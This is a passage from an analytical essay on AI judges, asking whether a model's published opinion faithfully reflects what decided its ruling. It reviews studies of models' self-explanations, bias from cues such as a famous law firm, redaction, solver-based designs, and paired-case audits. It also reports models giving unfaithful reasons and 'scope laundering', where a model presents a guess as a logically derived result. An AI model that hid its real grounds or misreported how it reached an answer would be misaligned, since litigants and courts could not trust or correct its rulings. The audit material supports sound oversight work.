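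Posner and Saran doubt that all the judges' departures were errors, since South Dakota's standard leaves room for judgment and may let a court consider which state's law is better. If some weren't errors, the judges' accuracy was above 52%. Their opinions would be no more faithful, though, because the 17 judges who avoided the cap still didn't say that the cap mattered to them.

GPT-5's perfect score also limits what the experiment can show about hidden influences. A cue matters most when a case is close, and this case evidently wasn't close for GPT-5. If GPT-5 favored famous law firms only when the law was uncertain, all 200 results would have been the same. Posner and Saran tested sympathy, not wealth, rural origin or the prestige of a party, and researchers have found that each of those factors affects some models' rulings in other cases.

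### What follows from parity

The parity argument is that human judges' opinions often don't report what decided the case, so it is unreasonable to demand more of an AI judge.

The experiments only partly support the first step. Judges in several countries responded to a general's character, and the American judges never mentioned it. But Klerman and Spamann found no effect of sympathy in the accident case. Kahan and Evans et al. found that legal training and experience seem to protect judges from politically biased reasoning, though only on legal questions. Nobody knows how often real published opinions omit what decided the case. The comparison with GPT-5 also weakens the argument, because it is harder to argue that we can't expect more than human performance when the doctrine a machine cites reliably controls its rulings.

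Even with the same error rate, humans and machines would err in different cases. GPT-4.1, one of the models Posner and Saran tried on the accident case, followed the law in 50% of runs, almost exactly the judges' rate. It was right every time in South Dakota and wrong every time in Wyoming, apparently because it always chose the law of the state where the parties lived. Ten of the 13 human judges who sat in Wyoming got the answer right. If Wyoming gave all such cases to GPT-4.1, every litigant would get the wrong law.

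Appeals correct errors partly because judges differ. Suppose an irrelevant factor sways each judge in one case out of five, independently of the others. A panel of three that decides by majority then goes wrong about 10% of the time (3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³). If the panel is three copies of one model, and the same files mislead every copy, it goes wrong 20% of the time, no better than a single copy. Real judges fall between these cases because they influence one another. Yoresh and Zou (2026), in *The lifecycle of judicial bias*, found that working with biased colleagues made judges 3.2 percentage points less likely to acquit defendants of other religions, an effect that lasted more than a year.

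On the other hand, a uniform error is easy to find. A few runs of the Wyoming file would have exposed GPT-4.1's error, and fixing or replacing the model would correct every later case at once. Nobody can test a judge this way, because she remembers the first file when she reads the second. Spamann and Klöhn needed dozens of judges to estimate an average, and in Posner and Saran's reanalysis the plausible range for the effect of the general's character runs from 8 to 61 percentage points. Reruns of a model aren't perfectly stable either. When Posner and Saran repeated their GPT-4o experiment with the same settings, 24 of the 100 rulings changed, but the overall pattern held, and they could always run it again. Whether uniformity makes an AI judge safer or more dangerous than a bench of varied humans therefore depends largely on whether someone tests it before it decides thousands of cases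 and keeps testing it afterward.

That human judges share this failing answers one objection to replacing them with an AI. If the tenant's only alternative is a human judge who would favor the famous firm just as much and say just as little about it, she gains nothing when the court rejects the AI for its unfaithful opinions. Critics who would keep the human judge need another reason, such as the judge's accountability.

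Human judges may have hidden motives too, but that is a much weaker answer to someone who wants the AI judge tested, because a court can rerun a program but not a judge. For human judges, courts rely on other protections, such as colleagues who think differently and public argument about a judge's record. Replacing many judges with one program weakens some of these protections. In a lecture described in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner said of close calls, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it."

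Posner and Saran write that an AI judge that fully matched the human judges in the war crimes case would go easier on a remorseful general and then justify its ruling by precedent. They find it hard to imagine any democracy accepting such a machine. Volokh could reply that the public already accepts judges who behave this way, and that the machine would at least be cheaper. But the public accepts those judges largely because it believes they are following the law, and a court that bought this machine would know from the start that the machine was not following it.

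## Whether an opinion can bind later rulings

A second tenant has also reported a broken boiler by text message, under the same standard lease. She wants to know whether the court will count her text as written notice, not why the first tenant lost. According to the published opinion, it won't. This suggests a third view of what an AI judge's opinion is for, which is to commit the court to deciding like cases alike, whatever caused the first ruling.

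### Reasons as commitments

The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer developed this idea in the articles *Precedent* (1987) and *Giving Reasons* (1995), and restated much of it in *Thinking Like a Lawyer* (2009). He observes that a reason is almost always broader than the decision it supports. Someone who says she is carrying an umbrella because rain is forecast implies that she will carry one on other days when rain is forecast. The California Supreme Court refused to treat a sand pile in which a boy suffocated as an "attractive nuisance", a hazard that owners must guard because it draws children. The court's explanation was about sand piles in general, so it covered every other sand pile.

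A court that gives a reason therefore takes on an obligation about cases it hasn't seen. Schauer compares this to making a promise, since people reasonably rely on the reason and it is wrong to invite that reliance and then undercut it. The obligation is only presumptive, and a later court can find a relevant difference between the cases. But a lawyer who has to argue around the court's own words has a harder job than one who can quote them. Broad reasons also restrict a court's future rulings more than narrow ones do, so a judge who explains little may be doing so out of caution rather than laziness.

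Courts sometimes break these commitments. In *Shelley v. Kraemer* (1948), the US Supreme Court held that private racial discrimination in a property deed becomes state action when a court enforces the deed. The same reason would have covered wills, trusts and trespass complaints, but the Court wasn't willing to apply it to all those cases. Critics can call this unprincipled by comparing the stated reason with the later rulings, without knowing what the justices were thinking in 1948. Anyone could do the same with an AI judge's published record.

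Schauer asks a court to keep, in later cases, to the reason it gave, even if that reason isn't what determined its ruling. He thinks many judicial opinions, perhaps most, are not fully candid, and he calls the supposed importance of candor "a substantial exaggeration".

Schauer points out in *On Treating Unlike Cases Alike* that the maxim "treat like cases alike" means almost nothing until someone specifies what makes cases alike. An AI judge that always rules for clients of a famous law firm is consistent if likeness depends on who the lawyers are. A published opinion replaces that standard with one a later tenant can read, such as whether a notice was signed, and the court's later rulings have to be consistent with the opinion.

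### Finding the rule in an opinion

Lawyers distinguish an opinion's holding, which later courts treat as the rule of the case, from its dicta, remarks that later courts can more easily disregard. Traditionally, the holding is whatever was necessary to support the result. *The Holistic Theory of Precedent* (Capps, 2026) cites Larry Alexander as a defender of the view that the holding carries a precedent's authority, and Randy Kozel as a critic who thinks this view fails both as a description of what courts do and as a guide to what they should do.

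*The Adjudicative Model of Precedent* (2023) examines a broader definition, under which a holding is any ruling that expressly resolves an issue in the case. After the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, adopted this definition, it became more likely to follow its own precedents when parties disputed what counted as a holding. But the definition tempts judges to decide more than they need to. This could matter more with an AI judge, which can write at length at almost no cost and might settle, in one opinion, a dozen points that the parties had barely argued.

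Arthur Goodhart's *Determining the Ratio Decidendi of a Case* (1930) puts less weight on the judge's words. Goodhart noticed that a case still sets a precedent even though the judge may have stated the rule too broadly or given a bad reason. He looked for the facts that the judge treated as material, and took the case to establish that those facts lead to that result. Names, dates and places normally aren't material unless the judge says they are.

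Suppose the AI judge rules against the first tenant because her text message was not a signed document, and adds that a signed letter would have been enough. The opinion also recounts, without comment, that her rent was three weeks late. Testers then rerun the file and find that only the rent makes a difference. With the rent paid on time she wins, and with a signed letter she still loses. These are the likely results for later tenants:

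| Later tenant | Following the stated rule | Following Goodhart's material facts | The same AI judge, without the opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text message, late rent | Landlord wins | Landlord wins | Landlord wins |
| Text message, rent on time | Landlord wins | Unsettled | Tenant wins |
| Unsigned typed letter, late rent | Landlord wins | Unsettled | Landlord wins |
| Signed letter, late rent | Tenant wins | Unsettled | Landlord wins |

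The second row is unsettled under Goodhart's approach because the first opinion mentioned the late rent and never set it aside, so a later court may well count it as material. In the third row, a court could still reason by analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* separates precedent, where the two cases count as the same, from analogy, where they are only similar. The last row is the harshest because that tenant read the opinion, posted a signed letter and still lost. A lawyer might tell her that the remark about signed letters was only a dictum, because the landlord would have won without it.

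Both methods extract a usable rule from an unfaithful opinion, but neither reliably predicts how the AI judge will rule on its own. If the law firm had determined the ruling, neither method would have detected it, because both start from the opinion's text.

Some opinions contain no clear rule. Stevens (2020) discusses such precedents in *Setting Precedents Without Making Norms?*, using the example of *Dillon v. Legg* (1968). In that case the California Supreme Court let a mother sue over the shock of seeing a car kill her daughter, and listed factors for later courts to weigh instead of drawing a boundary. If an AI judge wrote only opinions of this kind, it would be very hard to show that it had ruled inconsistently, since almost any later ruling would fit.

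### Evidence against a precedent

Lawyers occasionally argue that a precedent deserves less weight because of what led the court to its ruling. In 1996 Justice David Souter attacked *Hans v. Louisiana* (1890), which had stopped a bondholder from suing his own state. He argued that the Court had ruled that way because federal troops had left the South and it could no longer have enforced a judgment against Louisiana. Chief Justice William Rehnquist dismissed this as an "undocumented and highly speculative extralegal explanation". Barzun recounts the dispute in *Impeaching Precedent* (2013) and asks whether such evidence should count.

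Barzun's answer depends on why courts follow precedent. One reason is certainty. In a passage Barzun quotes from the 1987 article, Schauer wrote that the ability to predict a decision-maker "helps us plan our lives". Another reason is equal treatment. The motives behind the first ruling don't matter for either purpose, because people have relied on the rule whatever produced it. But courts may also follow a precedent because the earlier court probably got the law right. Evidence that the earlier court had some other aim removes that reason to defer. Barzun concludes that such evidence is relevant on the most persuasive accounts of why courts follow their own decisions.

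With an AI judge, this evidence would be much easier to get. The second tenant's lawyer could rerun the AI on the first case file and show that the rent, or the law firm, had determined the ruling. A court that follows AI opinions for the sake of certainty could reply that landlords across the city now rely on the signature rule, but a court that follows them because the AI is usually right would have to reconsider whether to follow this one.

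The case for deferring to an AI judge looks weak to begin with. Barzun traces part of the traditional case for deference to Edmund Burke's idea that the collective judgment of the past is wiser than one person's reasoning. Opinions by a hundred different judges may contain some of that wisdom, but a hundred opinions by one model are closer to the same judgment repeated. The remaining arguments are certainty and equal treatment, which are good reasons for the second tenant to want a fixed rule. But if the famous firm's name decided the first case, following the opinion means applying a rule that began as a favor to one landlord against every tenant who sends a text.

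### How a commitment reaches the next case

A language model doesn't remember the cases it has decided, so an opinion can affect its later rulings only if someone puts the opinion in the model's input or trains the model on it. How much the opinion's faithfulness matters depends on which method they use.

A higher court or a legislature can order other courts to follow an AI judge's opinion. If the opinion requires notice to be signed, a human judge can apply that rule to a later tenant regardless of how the AI judge reached its ruling, just as she can apply a statute without knowing why anyone voted for it.

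A court can also give the AI judge the opinion along with the second tenant's file. The result depends on how well the model follows precedents in its input. GPT-4o's rulings responded to precedent in the war crimes experiment, but in the CaseHOLD test, models often chose the same holding after researchers hid the cited case's name. A model might also find a way to distinguish the earlier case whenever the famous firm appears. All of this concerns how the model handles the second case, so the first opinion would serve equally well as a rule if a committee had written it.

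Finally, a court can supply nothing and rely on the model's disposition, assuming that whatever decided the first case will decide similar ones. Only this route depends on the opinion being faithful. If the missing signature decided the first case, the same model will tend to rule against the second tenant too. But if late rent decided it, a second tenant who pays on time will win, and the opinion will have been a poor guide to that ruling.

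Courts could avoid relying on disposition by always supplying the relevant opinions, but this would be difficult in routine cases. A US federal trial judge's decision doesn't bind other trial judges, or even the same judge in a later case. A housing court's AI could produce thousands of opinions that nobody has a duty to follow, some contradicting others. Software would have to select which opinions to show the model, and would sometimes select poorly. Tenants and landlords would read a few opinions and assume that the system will keep behaving as those opinions describe.

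A rule doesn't settle how to apply its words either. If the second tenant sent an email with her name typed at the bottom, the AI judge would have to decide whether she had signed it. *Against AI Jurisprudence* (Pruss and Allen, 2025) criticizes judges who hope that language models can settle such questions objectively. To decide whether a sign forbidding vehicles in a park applies to strollers, for example, a judge could ask a model what share of the public would call a stroller a vehicle, or measure how close the two words are in the model's numerical representations. Pruss and Allen argue that the judge still exercises discretion in making choices like these. An AI judge interpreting its own earlier opinion has similar discretion, and a preference for one law firm could influence how it reads "signed".

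### A judge with no face to lose

Human judges have social reasons to keep their commitments. Colleagues and lawyers remember what a judge wrote, and she may be embarrassed to contradict it. Volokh considers this in discussing how politicians might choose an AI for a high court. People usually object to asking human nominees about particular future cases because the nominees would feel obliged to stick to their answers. He thinks evaluators could ask a program such questions, since it "presumably wouldn't worry about losing face" if it later ruled differently.

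He is writing about test questions, not precedent, and there the lack of embarrassment is an advantage. It would also make an AI judge readier to correct a mistake, but it removes one of the pressures that make a human judge's published reasons worth relying on. An AI judge will follow its earlier reasons reliably only if the court's rules or the system's design make it do so.

Volokh also suggests replacing AI judges about every three years and rerunning the persuasion test on the versions then available. This answers a worry, raised by Re and Solow-Niederman, that AI adjudicators might never change while society does. To stop judicial philosophy from swinging every three years, he would keep the group of evaluators stable, perhaps by giving them staggered 18-year terms.

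A stable panel would probably favor candidates that respect precedent, since experienced lawyers find such opinions more persuasive. But the panel would be judging how well the new model argues, not whether it decides the old files as its predecessor did. After a replacement, other courts can still follow the old model's published opinions, and the court can supply them to the new model, but the old model's disposition to rule in certain ways is lost. The new model could pass the test easily and still take a different view of text messages, and the change would not be stated in any opinion.

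A court could reduce this risk by running the new model on a sample of past files before adopting it and publishing the differences. It would need to do this often, because commercial models are replaced more often than every three years. For example, two 2026 studies of model explanations tested different versions of Claude, Opus 4.5 and Opus 5.5.

### Predicting the next ruling from the last opinion

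Researchers can test whether an explanation reveals a model's disposition by asking someone to make predictions from it. Counterfactual simulatability is the degree to which a person or program that has seen a model's explanation can predict its answers to altered versions of the question. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, have a predictor guess each answer twice. The first time, the predictor sees only the original question, the model's answer and the altered question. The second time it also sees the explanation. They calculate:

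- Simulatability gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it
- Normalized gain = simulatability gain ÷ (1 − accuracy without the explanation)

Suppose a lawyer tries to predict how the AI judge will rule in 100 disputes that closely resemble the first tenant's. Knowing only who won that case, she gets 70 right. After reading the opinion, she gets 79 right. She gained 9 percentage points out of a possible 30, so the normalized gain is 9 ÷ 30, or 30%. A normalized gain of 100% would mean that she predicted every ruling correctly after reading the opinion, and a negative one would mean that her predictions got worse after she read it. Her 79% accuracy alone would make the opinion look far more informative than it is, because she was already 70% accurate without it.

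Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, whether an employee will leave and which people a car should spare in an unavoidable crash. In most pairs, both questions came from real data and differed in at most two features. Five models, including some of the 18, predicted the tested models' answers. Explanations improved these predictions for every model tested, with normalized gains of 11 to 37%. For the best models, the explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions.

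This is the best evidence that a model's stated reasons help predict what it will do next. But when Mayne and colleagues gave the predictors explanations by a different model that had reached the same answer, roughly nine-tenths of the gain remained. The normalized gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family and from 30.2% to 28.0% for Claude 4.5. Because self-explanations did better in all five families, Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves, which seems right. Still, an AI judge's opinion might help the second tenant mainly because it describes how any competent system would decide such cases.

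Some explanations made predictions worse. In the ten models for which the study lists figures, 6 to 15% of explanations were "highly misleading", meaning that all five predictors got the next answer wrong. In one crash dilemma, going straight would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. GPT-5.2 went straight, explaining that when the numbers are equal it follows the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men. This is a broken commitment of the kind Schauer describes, but it wasn't typical of how the errors arose. In predictions of people's income, changes in education and occupation made misleading explanations more likely, while changes in race, sex and age made no clear difference.

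The gain also varied widely by subject, averaging 43% on diabetes questions and only 6% on the crash dilemmas. Disputes about whether a punishment is fair or a landlord acted reasonably may be more like the dilemmas, but nobody can infer the gain for legal cases from either result. Each question had two possible answers and a short list of features, and the researchers note that extending the measure to free text is still an open problem.

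### Naming what would have changed the result

The first tenant might ask the AI judge what notice would have been good enough. A faithful answer would state the commitment exactly, and later tenants could act on it. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested whether models can answer such questions about themselves. They recorded each model's prediction for every combination of a few features, such as age and education. They then asked the model to revise a case so that its prediction would change. Because they had the full set of predictions, they could check whether the revision changed the prediction and whether a smaller one would have.

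When the seven models could make any change, their revisions nearly always worked but went much further than necessary. OpenAI's o3, asked how a house would have to differ for it to predict a price above $1.5 million, chose the largest house available in 46% of cases. When asked for the smallest sufficient change, the models usually changed too little. On the income questions, the share of revisions that worked fell from 97% to 36%. In the tenant's case, an AI judge free to make any change would say that the tenant would have won with a signed letter sent by courier a month earlier and all the rent paid, which is probably true but of little use. Asked for the smallest change, it might say that an email would have been enough, even though the tenant might have lost with an email too.

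Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, likewise found that models' predictions often disagreed with their own account of what would change them. One reason may be that models don't try to predict their own behavior. In 30 traces that Mayne and Kearns's team read, a DeepSeek model treated the decision as if some other system had made it. Explicitly instructing it to predict its own behavior raised the share of revisions that worked only from 21% to 23%.

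The results of the two studies, both led by Harry Mayne, conflict less than their titles suggest. The 2026 study measures whether an explanation improves another reader's predictions on average, so an explanation scores well if it correctly indicates which way a factor affects the answer. In the 2025 study, the model has to find the exact point at which its answer changes. A lawyer can learn from an opinion that late rent counts against tenants, and predict more rulings correctly, even if the AI judge can't tell her whether being two weeks late is enough to change the ruling.

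Arunkumar (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, had 20 models explain refusals that a separate set of exact rules had produced, so he could calculate what would have reversed each one. In one case, a family applying for US public housing has too many assets and also owns a suitable home, and either fact alone disqualifies it. Gemma-4-12B correctly explains that the assets exceed the limit, but if the family reduces them and reapplies, it will be refused again because of the home.

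Arunkumar counts an explanation as giving recourse if some change to the facts it cites would reverse the decision. In six of the seven rule systems, citing a single correct reason almost never gave recourse when two or more applied. A reason that helped determine a decision can therefore be a poor guide to reversing it. When a court refuses a claim for one reason, it commits itself to refusing similar claims, but not to granting a claim that avoids only that fault. A tenant whose notice was both late and misaddressed needs an opinion that mentions both defects. When Arunkumar told models to name every rule that caused the refusal, the share of explanations giving recourse rose for all 14 open models that had been below 90%.

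He also found that a review's usefulness depends on the question reviewers ask. Language models approved nearly all explanations when asked whether the reasons were correct. But when GPT-6 Luna was asked whether acting on an explanation would work, it scored a working explanation above a failing one about 97% of the time.

Arunkumar's results seem to contradict the 2025 study by Mayne and Kearns's team, which found no benefit from longer reasoning. In his tests of refusals with several reasons, four models gave recourse in 40 to 77% of cases when they reasoned little or not at all, and in 89 to 99% when they reasoned at length. The results probably differ because his models were given the rules and could work through them step by step, whereas a model predicting its own behavior has no written rule to work from. When he withheld the rules from the strongest open model, its rate fell from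 97% to 58%.

This favors giving the AI judge its earlier opinions over trusting its disposition. The support is indirect, because Arunkumar's models explained decisions without making any, and a model that can describe a rule perfectly may still not follow it when deciding a case.

### Getting the same ruling twice

A court that can't reliably reach the same ruling on the same case can't follow its own rule, even if its opinion accurately explained the original ruling. Because a model's answers and explanations can vary between identical runs, *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns against treating a single run as definitive evidence of faithfulness. Legal rulings varied when Posner and Saran reran the war crimes appeal and when Sadhu and colleagues reworded their questions.

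If an AI judge rules for the landlord in 60% of runs on a file, two tenants with identical files would get different rulings 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). Neither could tell from her opinion that the other result had been nearly as likely. Such inconsistency also limits how well any opinion can predict later rulings. Mayne, Kang and colleagues estimated that even a predictor who always knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer would reach a normalized gain of only 78%. The model's actual explanations achieved 36%, so inconsistency accounted for less than half of the shortfall.

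Setting the software to always pick the most likely token reduces variation between runs, but no two tenants' files have the same wording. Stability under rewording therefore matters more to a court than exact repetition. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues put the income question to Llama 3.3 70B in 50 wordings, and its predictions were stable except in a narrow band near the point where its answer changed. But the disputes that reach a judge are probably concentrated in that band, because the parties have good reason to settle when both can see who will win.

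A court could run each file 101 times and adopt the majority result. If each run had a 60% chance of favoring the landlord, he would win about 98% of these votes, and identical files would get the same ruling about 96% of the time. But majority voting would make rulings more consistent whether they followed a rule or a bias. If the famous firm raises the landlord's chance from 40% to 60% on each run, majority voting raises his chance of winning the case from about 2% to 98%. The court would then be highly consistent, but the second tenant would still have read the wrong reason in the first tenant's opinion.

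## Ways to make a ruling depend on its published reasons

Majority voting leaves a misleading opinion in place. Other designs try to keep an improper influence from reaching the ruling, or let it through only in text that the parties can read and challenge. Volokh's generate-and-select machine does not do this, and neither does steering a model to disclose more cues.

### Hiding what should not matter

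The simplest way to stop an AI judge from favoring a famous law firm is to delete the firm's name before the judge reads the file. California does something similar with race. A 2022 law requires prosecutors to make an initial charging decision from a police report with names, explicit mentions of race, and descriptions of skin color removed. They do this before their ordinary evaluation of the case, according to the Commission on State Mandates' *Race-Blind Charging* (2026). Guidelines announced in the Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Race-Blind Charging Guidelines for Prosecutors* (2024) also cover how to document charging decisions and share anonymous data with researchers.

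Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, evaluated bc2, a program they developed that uses a language model to make these deletions. Prosecutors used it on at least 119,030 cases in 2025. In 3.3% of the reports they tested, it missed something that the law requires it to remove. An earlier version did worse, partly because it overlooked abbreviations such as "B/M" for a Black man.

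Even a perfect redaction leaves proxies, details that go along with the deleted fact. To measure them, Walia and colleagues predicted from 1,445 reports whether the arrested person was white. The table shows how often the prediction would correctly pick out the report about a white person from two reports from the same county, only one of which was about a white person, compared with half the time by guessing.

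| Information available | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|
| Full report | 82.1% |
| After the deletions California requires | 70.2% |
| After bc2's further deletions, such as addresses and hairstyles | 62.7% |
| Only the alleged offense, county demographics and a few basic features | 52.9% |

These figures assume that every deletion succeeds, so what remains comes from proxies such as a car, a job or a way of speaking. Some proxies have to stay. A prosecutor may need a victim's exact words even if the dialect suggests the victim's race. In the boiler dispute, the famous firm's house style might identify it even without a letterhead, but the court can't delete the firm's arguments.

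Redaction guarantees that a deleted name can't affect the ruling directly, but it doesn't address influences that nobody thought to delete, or bias that shaped the case earlier, an objection that *Justice without Sight?* raises against the California law. The validation study measures what a reader could infer about race, not whether charging became fairer. Walia and colleagues suggest that prosecutors in some counties might assume every suspect belongs to a disadvantaged group and treat them all more harshly.

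Training a model to ignore a trait is not an easy substitute. When El Kacemi and colleagues retrained their human rights classifier using pairs of explicitly gendered words, the gender gap in its predictions didn't shrink either.

### Deriving the ruling from the reasons alone

A more ambitious design lets the case file affect the ruling only through the published reasons. One model reads the tenancy file and writes findings, for example that the lease requires a signed document and that the tenant's message had no signature. A second system derives the ruling from only these findings and the relevant rules. The firm's name can then affect the ruling only by changing what the first model writes.

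It matters that the second system can't see the file. In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models tasks in which an intermediate step, such as a checklist, fully determines the answer. In one task, a model marks a chemistry student's work against six to eight true-or-false items and then gives a score, which follows from the items by arithmetic. The researchers changed some of the items and asked for the score again, with the student's work still in view.

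Models often failed to update their answers after the researchers edited an intermediate step. On three of the four tasks, the share of cases in which the answer matched the step before the edit was 18 to 23 percentage points higher than the share in which it matched both before and after. Part of that gap is due to unreliability. Qwen-3 32B's chemistry scores matched the checklist in 85% of cases before the edit and 86% afterwards, but in only 75% of cases did they match both times. Unreliability is a harder explanation to apply to other results, such as those from tracing a short computer program. The largest Qwen model's answer matched its trace 74% of the time, but only 17% after the researchers altered a value in the trace. The model could probably work out the answer from the program itself.

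Stronger instructions didn't reliably help. When the researchers told Qwen-3 8B to treat the intermediate step as the ultimate truth, the share of answers that matched it both times rose from 52% to 63% in chemistry but fell from 31% to 21% in fact-checking. It worked much better to have the model pass its checklist to ordinary software that computed the answer, which brought the gap below three points in most configurations. Somov and colleagues tested no legal tasks and switched off the Qwen models' extended reasoning, so a current AI judge might follow its own findings more closely. But a court has little reason to rely on that when it can withhold the file from the system that makes the ruling.

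*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tested a looser version on five small models that compared summaries. Each model wrote notes with supporting quotations, which were then locked, and scored the summaries from those notes. The researchers put misleading labels on the summaries, recorded a verdict, and then revealed the true labels. Models asked directly for a verdict changed it 76 to 85% of the time, while those that worked from locked notes changed it 5 to 22% of the time. Asking for an assessment by criteria without locking the notes barely helped.

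These figures probably overstate how well the method would work in courts. Most of the pairs were two paraphrases with the same content, and models with locked notes usually called them equal when shown no labels. A model can avoid changing its verdict by answering "tie" every time, but a court has to rule for one side.

Even complete separation has a serious weakness, because the first model may choose its reasons to reach a particular result. Suppose it reads the lease as requiring a signature in 90% of runs with the famous firm and 60% of runs with the unknown one. If the second system applies each finding perfectly, the landlord wins 90% and 60% of the time, so the bias is just as large. The published reading of the lease did determine the ruling, but the opinion still leaves out why the AI judge chose that reading.

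The tenant does gain something on appeal. If the higher court decides that a text message is valid notice, it can change that finding, keep the others and rerun only the last step. The AI judge then can't search the file for a new reason to evict her, such as late rent, as it could if the whole case went back to it.

### Giving the last step to a solver

A solver, a program that checks what follows from a set of logical formulas, can replace the second system. To test whether premise P proves conclusion H, it looks for a situation where P is true and H is false. If there is none, P proves H. If no situation makes both true, P rules H out. Otherwise P leaves the question open, and the answer is neutral.

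If the formulas make notice valid only when it is signed, and record the tenant's message as unsigned, the solver will find the notice invalid no matter who represents the landlord. Anyone with the formulas can repeat the check. This is the strongest guarantee any of these designs offers, but it covers only the step from the formulas to the conclusion.

In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) had five language models translate clauses from real nondisclosure agreements into formulas for the Z3 solver. Fewer conclusions followed by strict logic than lawyers expect. When the researchers relabeled 400 examples by the solver's standard, they changed 71 conclusions that earlier annotators had accepted as proved to neutral. For example, one clause limited the use of information to "the purpose for which it was disclosed". It doesn't follow that the recipient may use the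 information only for purposes stated in the agreement, unless the agreement states that purpose.

The models also added rules that were not in the original clauses. For example, one clause required each party to return materials on request within a number of days that had been left blank. The translation added permissions and continuing obligations.

The solver reached the correct conclusion for 42.1% of examples when Llama 3.1 8B translated them into formulas and 74.5% when Claude Sonnet 4.6 did. All five models did better when they reported a result themselves, with Claude reaching 83.0%. But in 15.3 to 52.5% of cases, depending on the model, they reported a definite answer as though it came from the formulas when the solver's answer was neutral. Wang and colleagues call this scope laundering. The highest rate, for Qwen2.5-72B, drops to 28.6% when cases with invalid code are excluded.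 A court can prevent scope laundering by running the solver itself and publishing the formulas with the output.

Checking the translation is harder. *Law And Order* (2026), a study of tax law, warns that a program can run without errors and still encode a different rule from the statute. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett's *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) tests translations of Texas statutes by turning the formulas back into English, translating that English into formulas again, and comparing the two sets. This catches many changes in meaning, but not an omission that appears in both sets. If the lease excuses written notice in an emergency and the first translation drops that exception, the English version and the second translation will lack it too. The method also handles rules one at a time, although statutes often depend on definitions elsewhere.

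In the boiler dispute, the solver would probably return "neutral" until someone added a formula specifying whether a text message counts as written. Wang and colleagues propose finding the smallest set of added assumptions that would settle such a question, then asking a lawyer whether to accept them. The famous firm could still influence that choice, but the tenant would know which assumption decided the case against her.

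### An audit with paired cases

The first three designs limit how an influence can reach the ruling. An audit measures whether it does. Here is how a court might test for the effect of a law firm before deploying an AI judge:

1. Collect several hundred past disputes, including close ones, and exclude any in which the firm's identity is legally relevant.
2. Make a famous-firm version and an unknown-firm version of each file, changing the name wherever it appears and rotating several firms.
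3. Make a third version that keeps the unknown firm but rewords about as much text as the swap changed. Have a lawyer confirm that the legal meaning is the same.
4. Run every version five times at the settings the court will use, without letting the model see earlier runs.
5. Check the audit itself. Changing the notice clause should change rulings, and two batches of identical files should show no effect.

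The third version matters because almost any edit can change a model's answer. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, found that swapping a patient's gender changed 14.9% of a model's answers to medical questions, while paraphrasing a sentence changed 14.1%. Paraphrases that altered more words changed more answers, so the rewording has to change about as many words as the swap does. Rerunning identical files isn't enough. In another medical test, 14 of 24 effects exceeded the variation between identical runs, but 12 of those were no larger than the effect of a paraphrase. Hu and colleagues didn't use a paraphrase baseline in their main analysis of Chinese court sentences, so some of the inconsistency they report may come from wording, though wording alone is less likely to explain a consistent bias against one group.

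An auditor should also measure whether changing a detail shifts the model's probabilities in a consistent direction. Yang and colleagues asked a model whether biographies described professors or nurses. Making the subject female changed only a few more answers than paraphrasing did, but it consistently moved the probabilities toward "nurse".

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of cases such a test needs. For paired rulings it comes to:

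n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V ÷ d²

Here d is the smallest effect worth detecting and V is the variance of the difference between paired rulings. The constants give an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of that size and a 5% chance of a false alarm. Suppose that in 10% of disputes the landlord wins only with the famous firm, and in 5% only with the unknown firm. The effect is then five percentage points, and V is 0.15 − 0.05², or 0.1475. The court needs 7.85 × 0.1475 ÷ 0.0025, or about 464 disputes.

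Other assumptions change the answer. The rows with five runs are based on the assumption that chance differences between runs contribute 0.10 of the variance, and that averaging the runs reduces this to 0.02.

| Design, for a five-point effect | Disputes needed |
|---|---|
| One run per version, 15% of pairs disagree | 464 |
| One run per version, 20% of pairs disagree | 621 |
| Five runs per version | 212 |
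| Five runs per version, testing 20 features with a stricter threshold for each | 404 |

Five runs on each of 212 disputes require 2,120 rulings, compared with 928 for one run on each of 464, so reruns make sense mainly when suitable files are scarce. Several rewordings of one file don't count as separate disputes either. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) accordingly treats each question and its paraphrases as a single unit.

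Miller advises against reducing noise by making the software always pick the most likely token, because this changes the behavior under test. An AI judge that would otherwise rule for the landlord 51% of the time would then rule for him every time. A court also needs to audit new models, since Hu and colleagues found no sign that newer or larger models were less biased.

Passing the audit doesn't prove that the AI judge is fair. With 464 disputes and one run per version, the margin of error is about 3.5 points either way, so a measured effect of two points could reflect a true effect of five. The court should decide beforehand how large an effect it will tolerate, and approve the system only if the whole range of uncertainty falls below that limit. It should publish the model version and settings, the features it swapped, the number of rulings that changed in each direction, the results for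 reworded files, and how often the opinions mentioned a feature that had changed the ruling. It should also keep some test files secret so the vendor can't tune the model to them.

### Rerunning one case on appeal

A losing party needs the same comparison on her own file. If the landlord wins 90% of runs with the famous firm and 60% with the unknown one, about 29 runs of each version would usually be enough to detect the difference. If the true figures are 60% and 55%, about 1,530 runs of each would be needed. A few dozen runs can therefore reveal a large influence on one case, but a small influence may be visible only across many cases. The reviewer would also need reworded versions, as in the larger audit.

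An updated model might rule differently regardless of which firm appears, so the court should keep the original model, or a contractual right to run that exact version, until the time for appeals has passed. It should also keep the standing instructions, the settings, and every document the software retrieved, in the original order, because the same search may return different documents a month later. If software redacted the file, the court should keep both the redacted and unredacted versions.

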